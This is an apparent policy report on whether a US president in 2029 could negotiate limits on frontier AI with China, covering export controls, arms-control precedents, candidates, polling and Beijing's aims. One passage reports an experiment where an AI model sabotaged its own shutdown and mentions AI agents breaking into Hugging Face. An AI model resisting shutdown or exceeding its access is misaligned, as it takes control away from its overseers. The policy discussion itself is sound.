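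Some conservatives think the United States already has leverage. Mark Beall, writing in the conservative outlet Townhall in May, said the Geneva talks had produced nothing because the United States lacked leverage then, but that it has leverage now. He wanted Trump and Xi to acknowledge the shared risk in one sentence and each appoint an official with the power to set up coordination. McGuire wants much more from a deal. It is quite possible that the United States already has enough leverage to get coordination but not limits.

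### Whether pressure would change Beijing's mind

Chinese commentators already suspect that safety talks are a cover for holding China back. According to Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Kimmel, the former US diplomat whose proposal for a working group appeared in ChinaTalk, thinks Beijing may see proposals for limits the same way. If Washington openly used a campaign of export controls to force China into a deal, that would tend to confirm the suspicion. The Brookings analysts agree with McGuire that chip controls don't belong in the talks, but they add that Washington should not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the job of the controls.

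McGuire replies that rivals can compete and cooperate at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, but they still signed treaties. Brookings quotes him as saying that even tougher controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The Shenzhen meeting gives him some support, since it went ahead despite the new chip restrictions. But Xi only had to talk there, which is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit under pressure.

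Pressure might also make Beijing race harder. Kimmel notes that China seems to be racing to match the American nuclear arsenal instead of negotiating while it is behind, and he considers this the better parallel for AI. China has had far fewer warheads than the United States ever since it became a nuclear power, and it has never agreed to a ceiling on them. McGuire could answer that China has never given up hope of catching up. That may be true, but his plan requires China to lose that hope, and the nuclear case shows how hard that could be to achieve.

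McGuire's best precedent, the 1987 treaty, has a similar weakness. He reports that Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions on arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A Chinese leader who believed that would go to great lengths to avoid Gorbachev's choice. The treaty is also a single case, and most of McGuire's other examples came when the two sides were at parity. He rejects waiting for China to catch up, the condition set in the China Books Review essay, because that would leave American security dependent on Chinese goodwill. That is a reasonable objection to waiting, but it does not make his approach more likely to work.

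The controls may be helping China's own chip industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique from mid-2025, reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had more or less conceded that the controls had failed and had sped up China's progress. It predicted that the shortage would ease as Chinese factories produced more. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cites a Chinese model, released in June, that may match Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity and that its developer reportedly trained on Chinese chips. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, also argued in the New York Times after visiting China that the controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are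 not the best bargaining chip* (2026) blames weak enforcement and says AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware.

McGuire agrees that the controls have loopholes but sees this as a reason to fix them. He says the controls have slowed China materially anyway, and that Washington could close the loopholes. There is still little evidence that China can do without American technology. If the reports are right, Chinese engineers have trained a model on Chinese chips, but that is weak evidence of how many chips China can make. If McGuire's figure of 2 percent is roughly correct, China can make very few in 2026.

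The harder question for a president in 2029 is how long this leverage will last. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, cite estimates that Western control of the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. They think ten years is achievable only with proper export controls. Their sources date from 2022 to 2024, so if the half-life is five years, much of the leverage could be gone by 2029. Anyone who wants to bargain from strength therefore has a reason to negotiate soon, which conflicts with a plan that begins by waiting.

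Pressure may also carry a military risk. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, and the Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might move against the island if it thought American companies were about to use those chips to reach human-level AI. This is speculation, but a strategy that tries to convince Beijing it is losing has to allow for a drastic response.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, opposes formal limits at any time. It cites treaties on battleships and biological weapons as warnings, and the two failed in different ways.

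In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. The agreement worked for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934. R Street argues that by then the other navies had planned around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while countries that complied restrained their own.

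R Street attributes both failures to the difficulty of checking compliance and the fact that breaking the agreement had few consequences. It thinks these problems would be worse with AI. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but they have no equivalent measure for an AI model, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The side that complies therefore falls behind the side that cheats. R Street recommends crisis lines, voluntary norms and continuous conversation instead. It was uneasy about Bessent's role because it feared that finance officials would return with binding commitments chosen because they looked good as summit results.

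The two examples are less damaging than R Street suggests. Japan gave formal notice in December 1934 and the limits ran until the end of 1936, so the other navies had two years' warning. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because he thought the country did not need them, so the United States would have gone without them whatever the Soviets signed. The convention also had no inspections, which makes it good evidence that governments cheat when nobody checks. R Street still has a fair point about false confidence, since the countries that complied did not anticipate the Soviet programme.

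R Street's alternative, a channel that commits neither side to anything, would be easy to agree on, but either side could ignore it. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further than R Street. They say China wants international rules for AI for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore the rules. The second is that China is behind, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, which other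 governments knew about but did nothing to stop. A more recent example would be the 2015 promise by China and the United States not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking, which Kimmel describes as short-lived and unenforceable.

Dodge and Hochberg would deny China chips, cloud access, chipmaking tools and skilled people for as long as possible. In practice this looks much like McGuire's campaign, so people confuse the two views. But McGuire wants the pressure to end in a negotiation, while Dodge and Hochberg see no such end point because they think the chance of any treaty limiting advanced AI work in authoritarian states is "essentially zero".

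### Trump and Vance: limits as surrender

The administration also opposes limits, but for a simpler reason. Trump has often warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he also called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and described the technology as "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that people must manage carefully.

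Trump also thinks people exaggerate the danger. 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports, says he told reporters in September that unnamed negative forces were hyping things that would never happen.

Vice President JD Vance accepts that AI carries risks but distrusts the companies that want governments to address them. Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) reports that he called their requests for regulation a possible "Trojan horse". Later that week he mocked executives who say they have built Frankenstein's monster and then propose a "one world governance structure" to contain it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them, according to Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026). He still wants Congress and the White House to agree on some domestic rules that address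 the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

The fear of surrendering a lead is well founded for some limits. Suppose both countries agreed never to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. American companies would reach the ceiling first and stop, and Chinese companies would then catch up, so the treaty would erase the American lead even though the limit would be the same for both countries. A requirement to test every frontier model before release would not by itself erase the lead, because it would delay both countries' companies at each step.

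Trump and Vance have mostly attacked global rules, which leaves some room for an arrangement between two governments. Trump has already taken steps in that direction by setting up the incident channel and speaking of "joint guardrails" with Xi. But at APEC he also objected to "anything" that would control the technology, and he has not said which limits, if any, he would consider. His administration has rejected limits and approved large chip sales to China, whereas McGuire wants to deny China chips in order to get a deal, and Dodge and Hochberg want to deny it chips without one.

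### Agreements between rivals that held

Some agreements between rivals have worked, which is evidence against the view that all of them are worthless. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and both stopped. Under the 1987 treaty they destroyed more than 2,600 missiles between them. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the whole Cold War system imperfect but remarkably successful, because few countries acquired nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That system included military alliances and export controls as well as treaties, so the treaties deserve only part of the credit. But it shows that governments can restrict a rival's access to technology and sign agreements with it at the same time.

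Opponents reply that the successes did not last. Dodge and Hochberg say the Soviets and later the Russians had an extremely poor record of compliance. Russia broke the 1987 treaty, and American officials raised the matter with senior Russians more than 30 times from 2013 onwards without result, according to New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control*. The United States then left the treaty in 2019. Still, the treaty permanently eliminated Soviet missiles, and the United States noticed the cheating and was free to respond. The treaty also held for more than two decades before Russia broke it, which makes it very different from the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

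A broader reply is that rivals can agree on arms control only when relations are already good enough to make it unnecessary. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that restraint can also improve relations, which in turn makes further restraint easier. It concedes that this is harder now, with several nuclear powers of unequal strength, than it was with two superpowers.

The agreements that held had some practical advantages. Each side could detect an atmospheric test with its own instruments, and the 1963 treaty let testing continue underground, so neither gave up the arms race by signing. Dodge and Hochberg say AI offers nothing comparable to detect, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email. Whether inspectors could monitor chips and data centres instead is a technical question. If they could, R Street's argument would be much weaker, since it rests on the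 difficulty of catching cheats. Dodge and Hochberg would still object, because they think the two governments' political aims are incompatible.

Their own alternative does not address one of the dangers they cite, though. In a 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade, an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when told to allow it. They conclude that stopping the spread of advanced AI is very important. But the model was American, as were the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and denying chips to China would not have prevented the sabotage or the break-in.

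## What the next president may want, and what voters and Congress would support

There is little evidence yet that the winner of the 2028 election will want limits on frontier AI that China also accepts, or will be free to offer something in exchange for them. Both would have to be true for the most hopeful view to hold, which is that Trump is the main American obstacle to a negotiation with China and that the obstacle will disappear when he leaves office. The likely candidates have mostly talked about rules for American companies, which a president can pursue without talking to China.

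Some of the pressures on Trump would also bear on his successor. In *With AI, what's more important for the U.S.* (Kelly and Feng, 2026), a conversation on the American broadcaster NPR, White House correspondent Emily Feng discussed what has shaped Trump's position. She named Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and David Sacks, an investor who used to be Trump's main AI adviser, both of whom want AI to advance quickly. She also pointed to about $1 trillion of investment in data centres this fiscal year, which is helping to support the economy, and to the fear among Trump's advisers that China would promise restraint and then use the time to overtake the United States. The next president may well listen to people other than Huang and Sacks, but would inherit the investment and probably hear the same warning about China.

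### The likely Republican candidates

The first primaries are more than a year away. Stokel-Walker (2026) picked out eight leading possible nominees in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, written for the AI policy publication Transformer. Three are Republicans: Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Florida governor Ron DeSantis.

Vance has a long record on domestic rules. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, he warned European leaders against burdensome regulation, and Stokel-Walker adds that Vance suspects large companies of wanting complicated rules that would shut out smaller competitors. But he is not against all regulation. In September he told reporters that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", according to The Tribune's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*.

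Vance spoke of a "long-term AI race" with China and stopped short of endorsing a pause. He thinks restrictions on American companies could give Beijing an advantage. He left open whether he would accept a limit that also applied to Chinese companies.

On 10 November, Rubio told reporters that American and Chinese officials had discussed AI safeguards "at a technical level" and heard each other's perspectives, and that the talks were "still a work in progress". IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that he wanted the subject raised at the coming summit and expected both governments to pursue their own national interests. He therefore accepts talking to Beijing about AI, but he described an exchange of views and proposed no limits. As a senator, Rubio was one of Beijing's best-known critics in Congress, and China sanctioned him twice in 2020.

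Both men work for Trump, so their public statements may reflect his policy more than what they would do as president. A vice president who wanted a deal with China would have little to gain by saying so now.

DeSantis is freer to disagree. In December 2025 he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Floridians, and he has opposed federal attempts to override state laws on AI. In 2023 he signed a law that restricts land purchases in Florida by many Chinese citizens. None of this shows whether he would negotiate with Beijing over frontier AI, but the land law would help protect him from the charge of being soft on China if he did.

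### The likely Democratic candidates

Of the five Democrats on Stokel-Walker's list, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia has made the clearest call for an international agreement. At a campaign rally in September, he said a capable president would "lead the world toward an AI treaty". *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which he also wanted the president to send inspectors into frontier laboratories and demand legislation from Congress.

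The inspectors and the legislation are domestic measures that a president could pursue whatever China did. The treaty would need China's participation, but Ossoff did not name China in that passage or describe what the treaty would limit. He was attacking Trump at a rally, where a candidate risks nothing by calling for a treaty. Still, the call commits him to the general idea of a treaty, and reporters can now ask what he would offer.

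Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a representative from New York, has gone further by co-sponsoring the House version of Sanders's bill, which would halt advanced AI development at home and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. In her own message to supporters, however, she stressed safety standards and public oversight, and argued that the men who own the technology companies are a greater threat than the machines. That argument is mainly about power within the United States, so a President Ocasio-Cortez might push hard for domestic controls and treat talks with Beijing as less urgent.

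Gavin Newsom is the governor of California, where several of the leading AI companies are based. On 18 September he ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches" that would let developers shut down their systems. He also said that Washington "needs to do its job". All of this concerns domestic policy. He has some experience of dealing with Chinese leaders because he met Xi in Beijing in October 2023, but that trip was largely about climate change and the meeting is poor evidence of what he would seek on AI.

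Pete Buttigieg, transportation secretary under Biden, said on NBC in September that AI "of course" threatens humanity. He wants the federal government to regulate AI as it does nuclear power and aviation, under rules that officials could revise every 30 days. He too wants a kill switch. His comparisons suggest how he would regulate American companies, but they could also support a case for negotiating abroad, because both industries operate under international agreements.

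Kamala Harris has a longer record on international AI policy. As vice president, she represented the United States at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, which China also attended, and she served in the administration that held the Geneva talks. When she accepted the Democratic nomination in 2024, she promised that the United States would lead the world in AI and that America, not China, would win the competition for the 21st century. Her record is compatible with dialogue, but it also shows that leading Democrats speak of a race with China.

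Early polling favours the three Democrats who have said the least about a treaty. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) put Harris at 20 percent and Newsom and Buttigieg at 14 percent each among 515 Democratic and Democratic-leaning voters. Such early polls partly measure name recognition and are a weak guide to who will win.

In August, Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to pause AI development, and whether they feared that regulation could cost the United States the AI race. About half did not respond, including Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg. None of the others embraced the pause, but almost none criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?"

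The mood among Democrats changed quickly after that, as AI executives issued their own warnings in September. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, called for federal rules and said the problem would require "international, leadership and collaboration". Candidates who avoided the subject in August could have detailed policies by the first primary. For now, voters have very little information for comparing how Democratic candidates would negotiate with China.

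### What the polls do and do not ask

Sixty-four percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast" in a poll that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published as the 2026 midterm elections approached. Another 27 percent called the pace "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject.

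Several other polls point the same way:

- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. The centre surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- Half of the voters in a poll described by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, said in September that AI was moving too fast.
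- More than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.
- In December, the Transformer series that includes Stokel-Walker's article carried a poll under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown".

A president could use these results to justify safety rules, but they are much weaker evidence of support for a deal with China. People want AI to slow down for many reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might be satisfied by a domestic law, and an agreement requiring both countries to test their models for biological dangers would not address that fear.

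A slowdown at home would also require no trust in China, while an agreement would require trusting it to comply and perhaps giving it something it wants. Slightly fewer than half of the AP-NORC respondents rated competing with China as highly important, so competition matters less to the public than it does to Trump. But voters who rank competition below safety can still object to a concession that helps a rival.

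Opposition to data centres is an even less reliable guide, though it has affected elections more than any other AI issue. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that voters approved limits on building them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The researchers had also polled 1,000 adults in August and asked those opposed to local data centres why. The largest group, 28 percent, cited the environment, while 15 percent cited their quality of life, 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent their utility bills. These voters could unintentionally weaken an American negotiator, because a country that stops building data centres for local reasons can't offer to stop in exchange for concessions.

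Two polls set AI safety against the race with China. In one, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach to AI that managed the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. But the question did not mention an agreement with China, and respondents could choose caution while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

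In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours more cautious development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. Fifty percent wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23 percent preferred to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* also reports that 63 percent wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, with support from 73 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats.

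The institute's results suggest that voters like the idea of American power keeping everyone safe, but they are not evidence that voters would accept an equal bargain in which American companies gave something up. The poll is also more than two years old, and much of the public alarm about AI came later.

None of these polls asked voters about an actual deal. Pollsters could usefully ask whether the United States should limit its most advanced AI if China accepted the same limit and each country could check on the other. They could then ask half the sample about a version in which China also received more American chips. A president would learn much more from the difference in support between the two versions than from another question about whether AI is moving too fast.

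Support for slowing down is also becoming more partisan. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Colvin reports that Pew Research Center surveys show Democrats becoming more alarmed over the last few years while Republicans have become less concerned. If this continues, a position on AI safety may become a sign of party loyalty, which would make it harder for the next president to build bipartisan support for an agreement.

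A deadly AI accident could change public opinion faster than any campaign. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who runs the security firm Gladstone AI with his brother Edouard, says he expects a rogue AI incident to kill people at some point and bring the US and Chinese presidents into direct talks. He imagines a month-long power failure that kills two million people. The scenario is speculative, but it is a reason not to treat a 2026 poll as a fixed limit on what voters would accept in 2029.

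### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress from the Republicans in November 2026. They gained nine Senate seats and will hold a majority of 56 to 44 when the new Congress meets in January, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). In the House, they had won 254 seats to the Republicans' 168 by 11 November, with 13 races uncalled, according to CNA's *Democrat Colom wins Mississippi Senate seat, becomes state's first Black senator*.

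This Congress will sit for Trump's last two years. Voters will elect the whole House again in 2028, along with about a third of the Senate, so the next president may face quite different majorities. But most senators will stay, including those elected to full terms in 2026, who will serve until January 2033. Their views on China will therefore matter in 2029, especially because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting.

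Republican leaders in Congress have tended to treat restraint on AI as a concession to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House until January, said in September that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. But the party is less united on domestic rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on legislation against the most catastrophic risks, including the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Jay Obernolte, a House Republican from California, has joined the Democrat Lori Trahan in proposing government auditors inside AI laboratories and a federal kill switch.

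A few Republicans have even supported a slowdown. Mike Rogers, the party's unsuccessful candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for one in September so that the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to halt frontier research. Neither proposal depended on China's agreement, so it is unclear how either man would have voted on a deal with China.

Senior Democrats have been more willing to speak of working with Beijing. Before Xi's September visit, Hillary Clinton, the former secretary of state, urged the administration to "come up with a plan to enlist the Chinese". Chris Murphy, a senator from Connecticut and a possible presidential candidate, has questioned the moral case for the race. According to Otterbein and Thompson, he wrote after visiting Silicon Valley that he could see very few "American values" guiding AI development there. But enlisting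 China, as Clinton proposed, is easier to defend than making concessions to it. Democrats would find it much harder to vote to relax export controls than to regulate American companies.

The Nvidia affair has made that vote harder. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage. Press reports then alleged that the administration had helped move hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to companies supplying the Chinese armed forces. Nvidia's board soon reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump, and Stokel-Walker notes that Vance reportedly played a part.

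Democrats can now attack chip sales to China as corrupt as well as dangerous. If they do, they would struggle to defend similar sales in 2029 in exchange for a safety agreement, even if the terms were better and the chips less powerful. Any offer of chips by Vance would revive questions about his role in the affair. DeSantis or another Republican who wanted to separate himself from Trump could promise tighter controls during the primary and then find it awkward to trade them away as president. The affair may fade before 2029, but for now it has made offering chips politically riskier for candidates in both parties.

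### What a Republican or a Democrat could do more easily

Presidents known for toughness towards a rival sometimes have more room to compromise with it. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who built his career on anti-communism before he visited Beijing in 1972. Opponents could not easily accuse him of sympathy for the Chinese government, and voters who shared his distrust could assume he had a practical reason for going. Ronald Reagan had a similar advantage with the 1987 missile treaty, although some conservatives accused him of naivety anyway. By this reasoning, Rubio could sign an agreement on frontier AI that Newsom would be called weak for signing.

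During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI because "we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). An American lead gives a president bargaining power with Beijing. If Chinese companies caught up before 2029, a hawkish president could lose that bargaining power but keep the reputation for toughness that protects the president from critics in Washington.

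The argument from toughness applies only to a president who wants to compromise. Nixon wanted better relations with China to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Vance has not identified anything comparable that he would gain from limits on AI, and a candidate who spent 2028 promising to win the AI race would have to explain in 2029 why both sides should slow down. Trump's record also suggests that toughness gives limited protection. His reputation helped him resume talks with Xi without much resistance from his party, but it did not prevent an uproar over chips.

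A Republican president who decided to negotiate would probably have an easier time in Congress than a Democrat would. Many Democrats already want limits on AI and would find it hard to oppose an agreement just because a Republican had signed it. Some Republicans would follow their own president. A Republican could also more credibly present a narrow deal, such as joint testing for biological dangers, as a way to protect the American lead.

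A Democratic president could more easily start with domestic law. With a Democratic Congress, he or she might secure a law requiring independent testing of frontier models before release, an idea with strong public support and some Republican backing. Opponents could block it in the Senate unless 60 senators agreed to end debate, so even a majority as large as the present one would need Republican votes. Once the law was in force, the president could ask Beijing to match a rule that American companies already obeyed, which would be easier to defend than a new sacrifice for China's benefit.

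Going further would expose a Democrat to the charge of being soft that Nixon avoided, especially if China wanted chips in return. A president can sometimes manage that risk. Barack Obama won Senate approval for a nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010 with the votes of 13 Republicans, after a long effort to reassure them about the American arsenal. A Democrat seeking similar support for an AI agreement would probably have to reassure Republicans that it preserved export controls and the American lead, the two things China would most want to change.

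## What Beijing wants from AI talks

Chinese leaders say that humans must keep control of AI. They also want global rules made through international bodies, wide access to open models, and an end to American restrictions on technology. A president who proposed limits on frontier AI in 2029 could appeal to their concern about control, but Beijing would also judge the proposal by its effect on the other aims. Chinese leaders deliberate in private, so outsiders can only infer each aim's importance from speeches, ministry statements and the government's demands on Chinese companies.

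### The stated aims

Xi (2026) covered all four aims in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered on 17 July at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and said governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". In the same passage, he urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Ng and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press, in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took this as a rebuke to Washington for its curbs on sharing technology. Xi argues that AI is dangerous enough for governments to manage together, but that no government may use the danger as a reason to deny the technology to others.

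Xi has also raised human control of AI with Trump, in Washington and again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific mechanism. On these occasions, Xi did not propose any limit on what companies may build.

Xi wants governments to agree on a common framework for global AI rules and common technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement creating it on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based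 AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organization operates outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists published at Stanford University, Trivium analyst Kendra Schaefer called the organisation a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and said it could also draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that it was gaining traction.

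Beijing's efforts to win over developing countries would complicate an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". If he joined the United States in restricting the most capable models, the governments he was addressing might feel that two rich powers had shut them out. Beijing might therefore want the UN or its own new organisation to endorse any limits, though this is inference. An American president would probably resist this.

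Xi's support for open models has a similar audience. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, as an alternative to costly Western systems. Openness also suits China's own industry. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe it as a response to a shortage of compute that, according to leading Chinese AI founders, leaves China about two years behind the United States. A ban on publishing powerful models would therefore reduce Beijing's commercial reach and diplomatic goodwill.

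But Chinese officials are growing more cautious about letting AI technology leave the country. In July the Commerce Ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu about tighter controls on technology transfer, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). By the end of October China had new AI export controls. Wagner and Lindblad said in *AI Safety in China* that these would not end open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang see policy moving towards three tiers, in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

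A government that reviews frontier models before release already accepts that some should not circulate freely, which gives an American negotiator a starting point. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina it was unclear whether the discussion of restrictions was driven by worry about unsafe AI or about know-how leaking to foreigners. If Beijing mainly fears leaks, it could keep its strongest models at home and still develop them as fast as possible.

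China's demand for an end to American restrictions is its most concrete aim, because officials repeat it whenever Washington adds a new rule. On 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

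### How seriously Chinese leaders take loss of control

Some American officials who dealt with Beijing on AI came away thinking that it had little interest in safety for its own sake. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, said the Chinese government used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States". Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) also reports her complaint that Beijing often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Another former official said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder". By this official's account, Beijing later agreed to talk for the standing it would gain, after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

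Both officials were describing a period when Chinese models were well behind American ones. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders then saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, and that they pay it more attention now that Chinese models are near the frontier. She says leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks on AI, but Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

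Arcesati thinks the Shanghai speech was also Xi's first known mention of loss of control of AI specifically. Xi had raised loss of control in January at a study session for the party's leadership, but he was talking about future technologies in general. Chinese policy had long called for AI to be "controllable", a word that could refer to cybersecurity, political control or a preference for domestic technology.

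The regulators' documents have moved in the same direction. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The second version, a year later, covered loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and introduced grades of risk. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter reported in September 2026 that a third version had appeared and that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

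There are still good reasons to doubt that Xi means what Western researchers mean by loss of control. Arcesati thinks an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before his speech, suggests that the party means something broader, including preserving human judgment and power as people come to rely on machines. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that some months earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that highly advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and arranges contacts between Chinese and foreign experts. A government that shared the think tank's view would have little reason to accept a burdensome limit to reduce that risk.

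China's leaders may both fear an AI accident and want chips. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess an AI system without access to it. The point is technically sound, but US officials could easily interpret it as a request for American technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that Xi told Trump in autumn 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" on AI and other fields. The American side did not acknowledge discussing AI at the time. Xi may have been worried about the technology, or wanted another topic on which Washington would treat China as an equal.

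Beijing's rules for its own companies are better evidence of what it wants than its statements to Americans, because the rules can slow Chinese developers down and Washington gives nothing in return for them.

### What Chinese companies must do, test and publish

Chinese law already lets the government stop a model from reaching the public. Companies that want to offer generative AI services must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, data and algorithms, and developers of large language models must pass a security assessment. The United States has no equivalent requirements, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 only encourages companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

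The assessment is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than it looks, because early Chinese regulation concentrated on political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of what the Chinese state calls safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A model could presumably satisfy a censor and still help someone design a weapon. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that officials have recently shifted their attention from what systems can say to what they can do.

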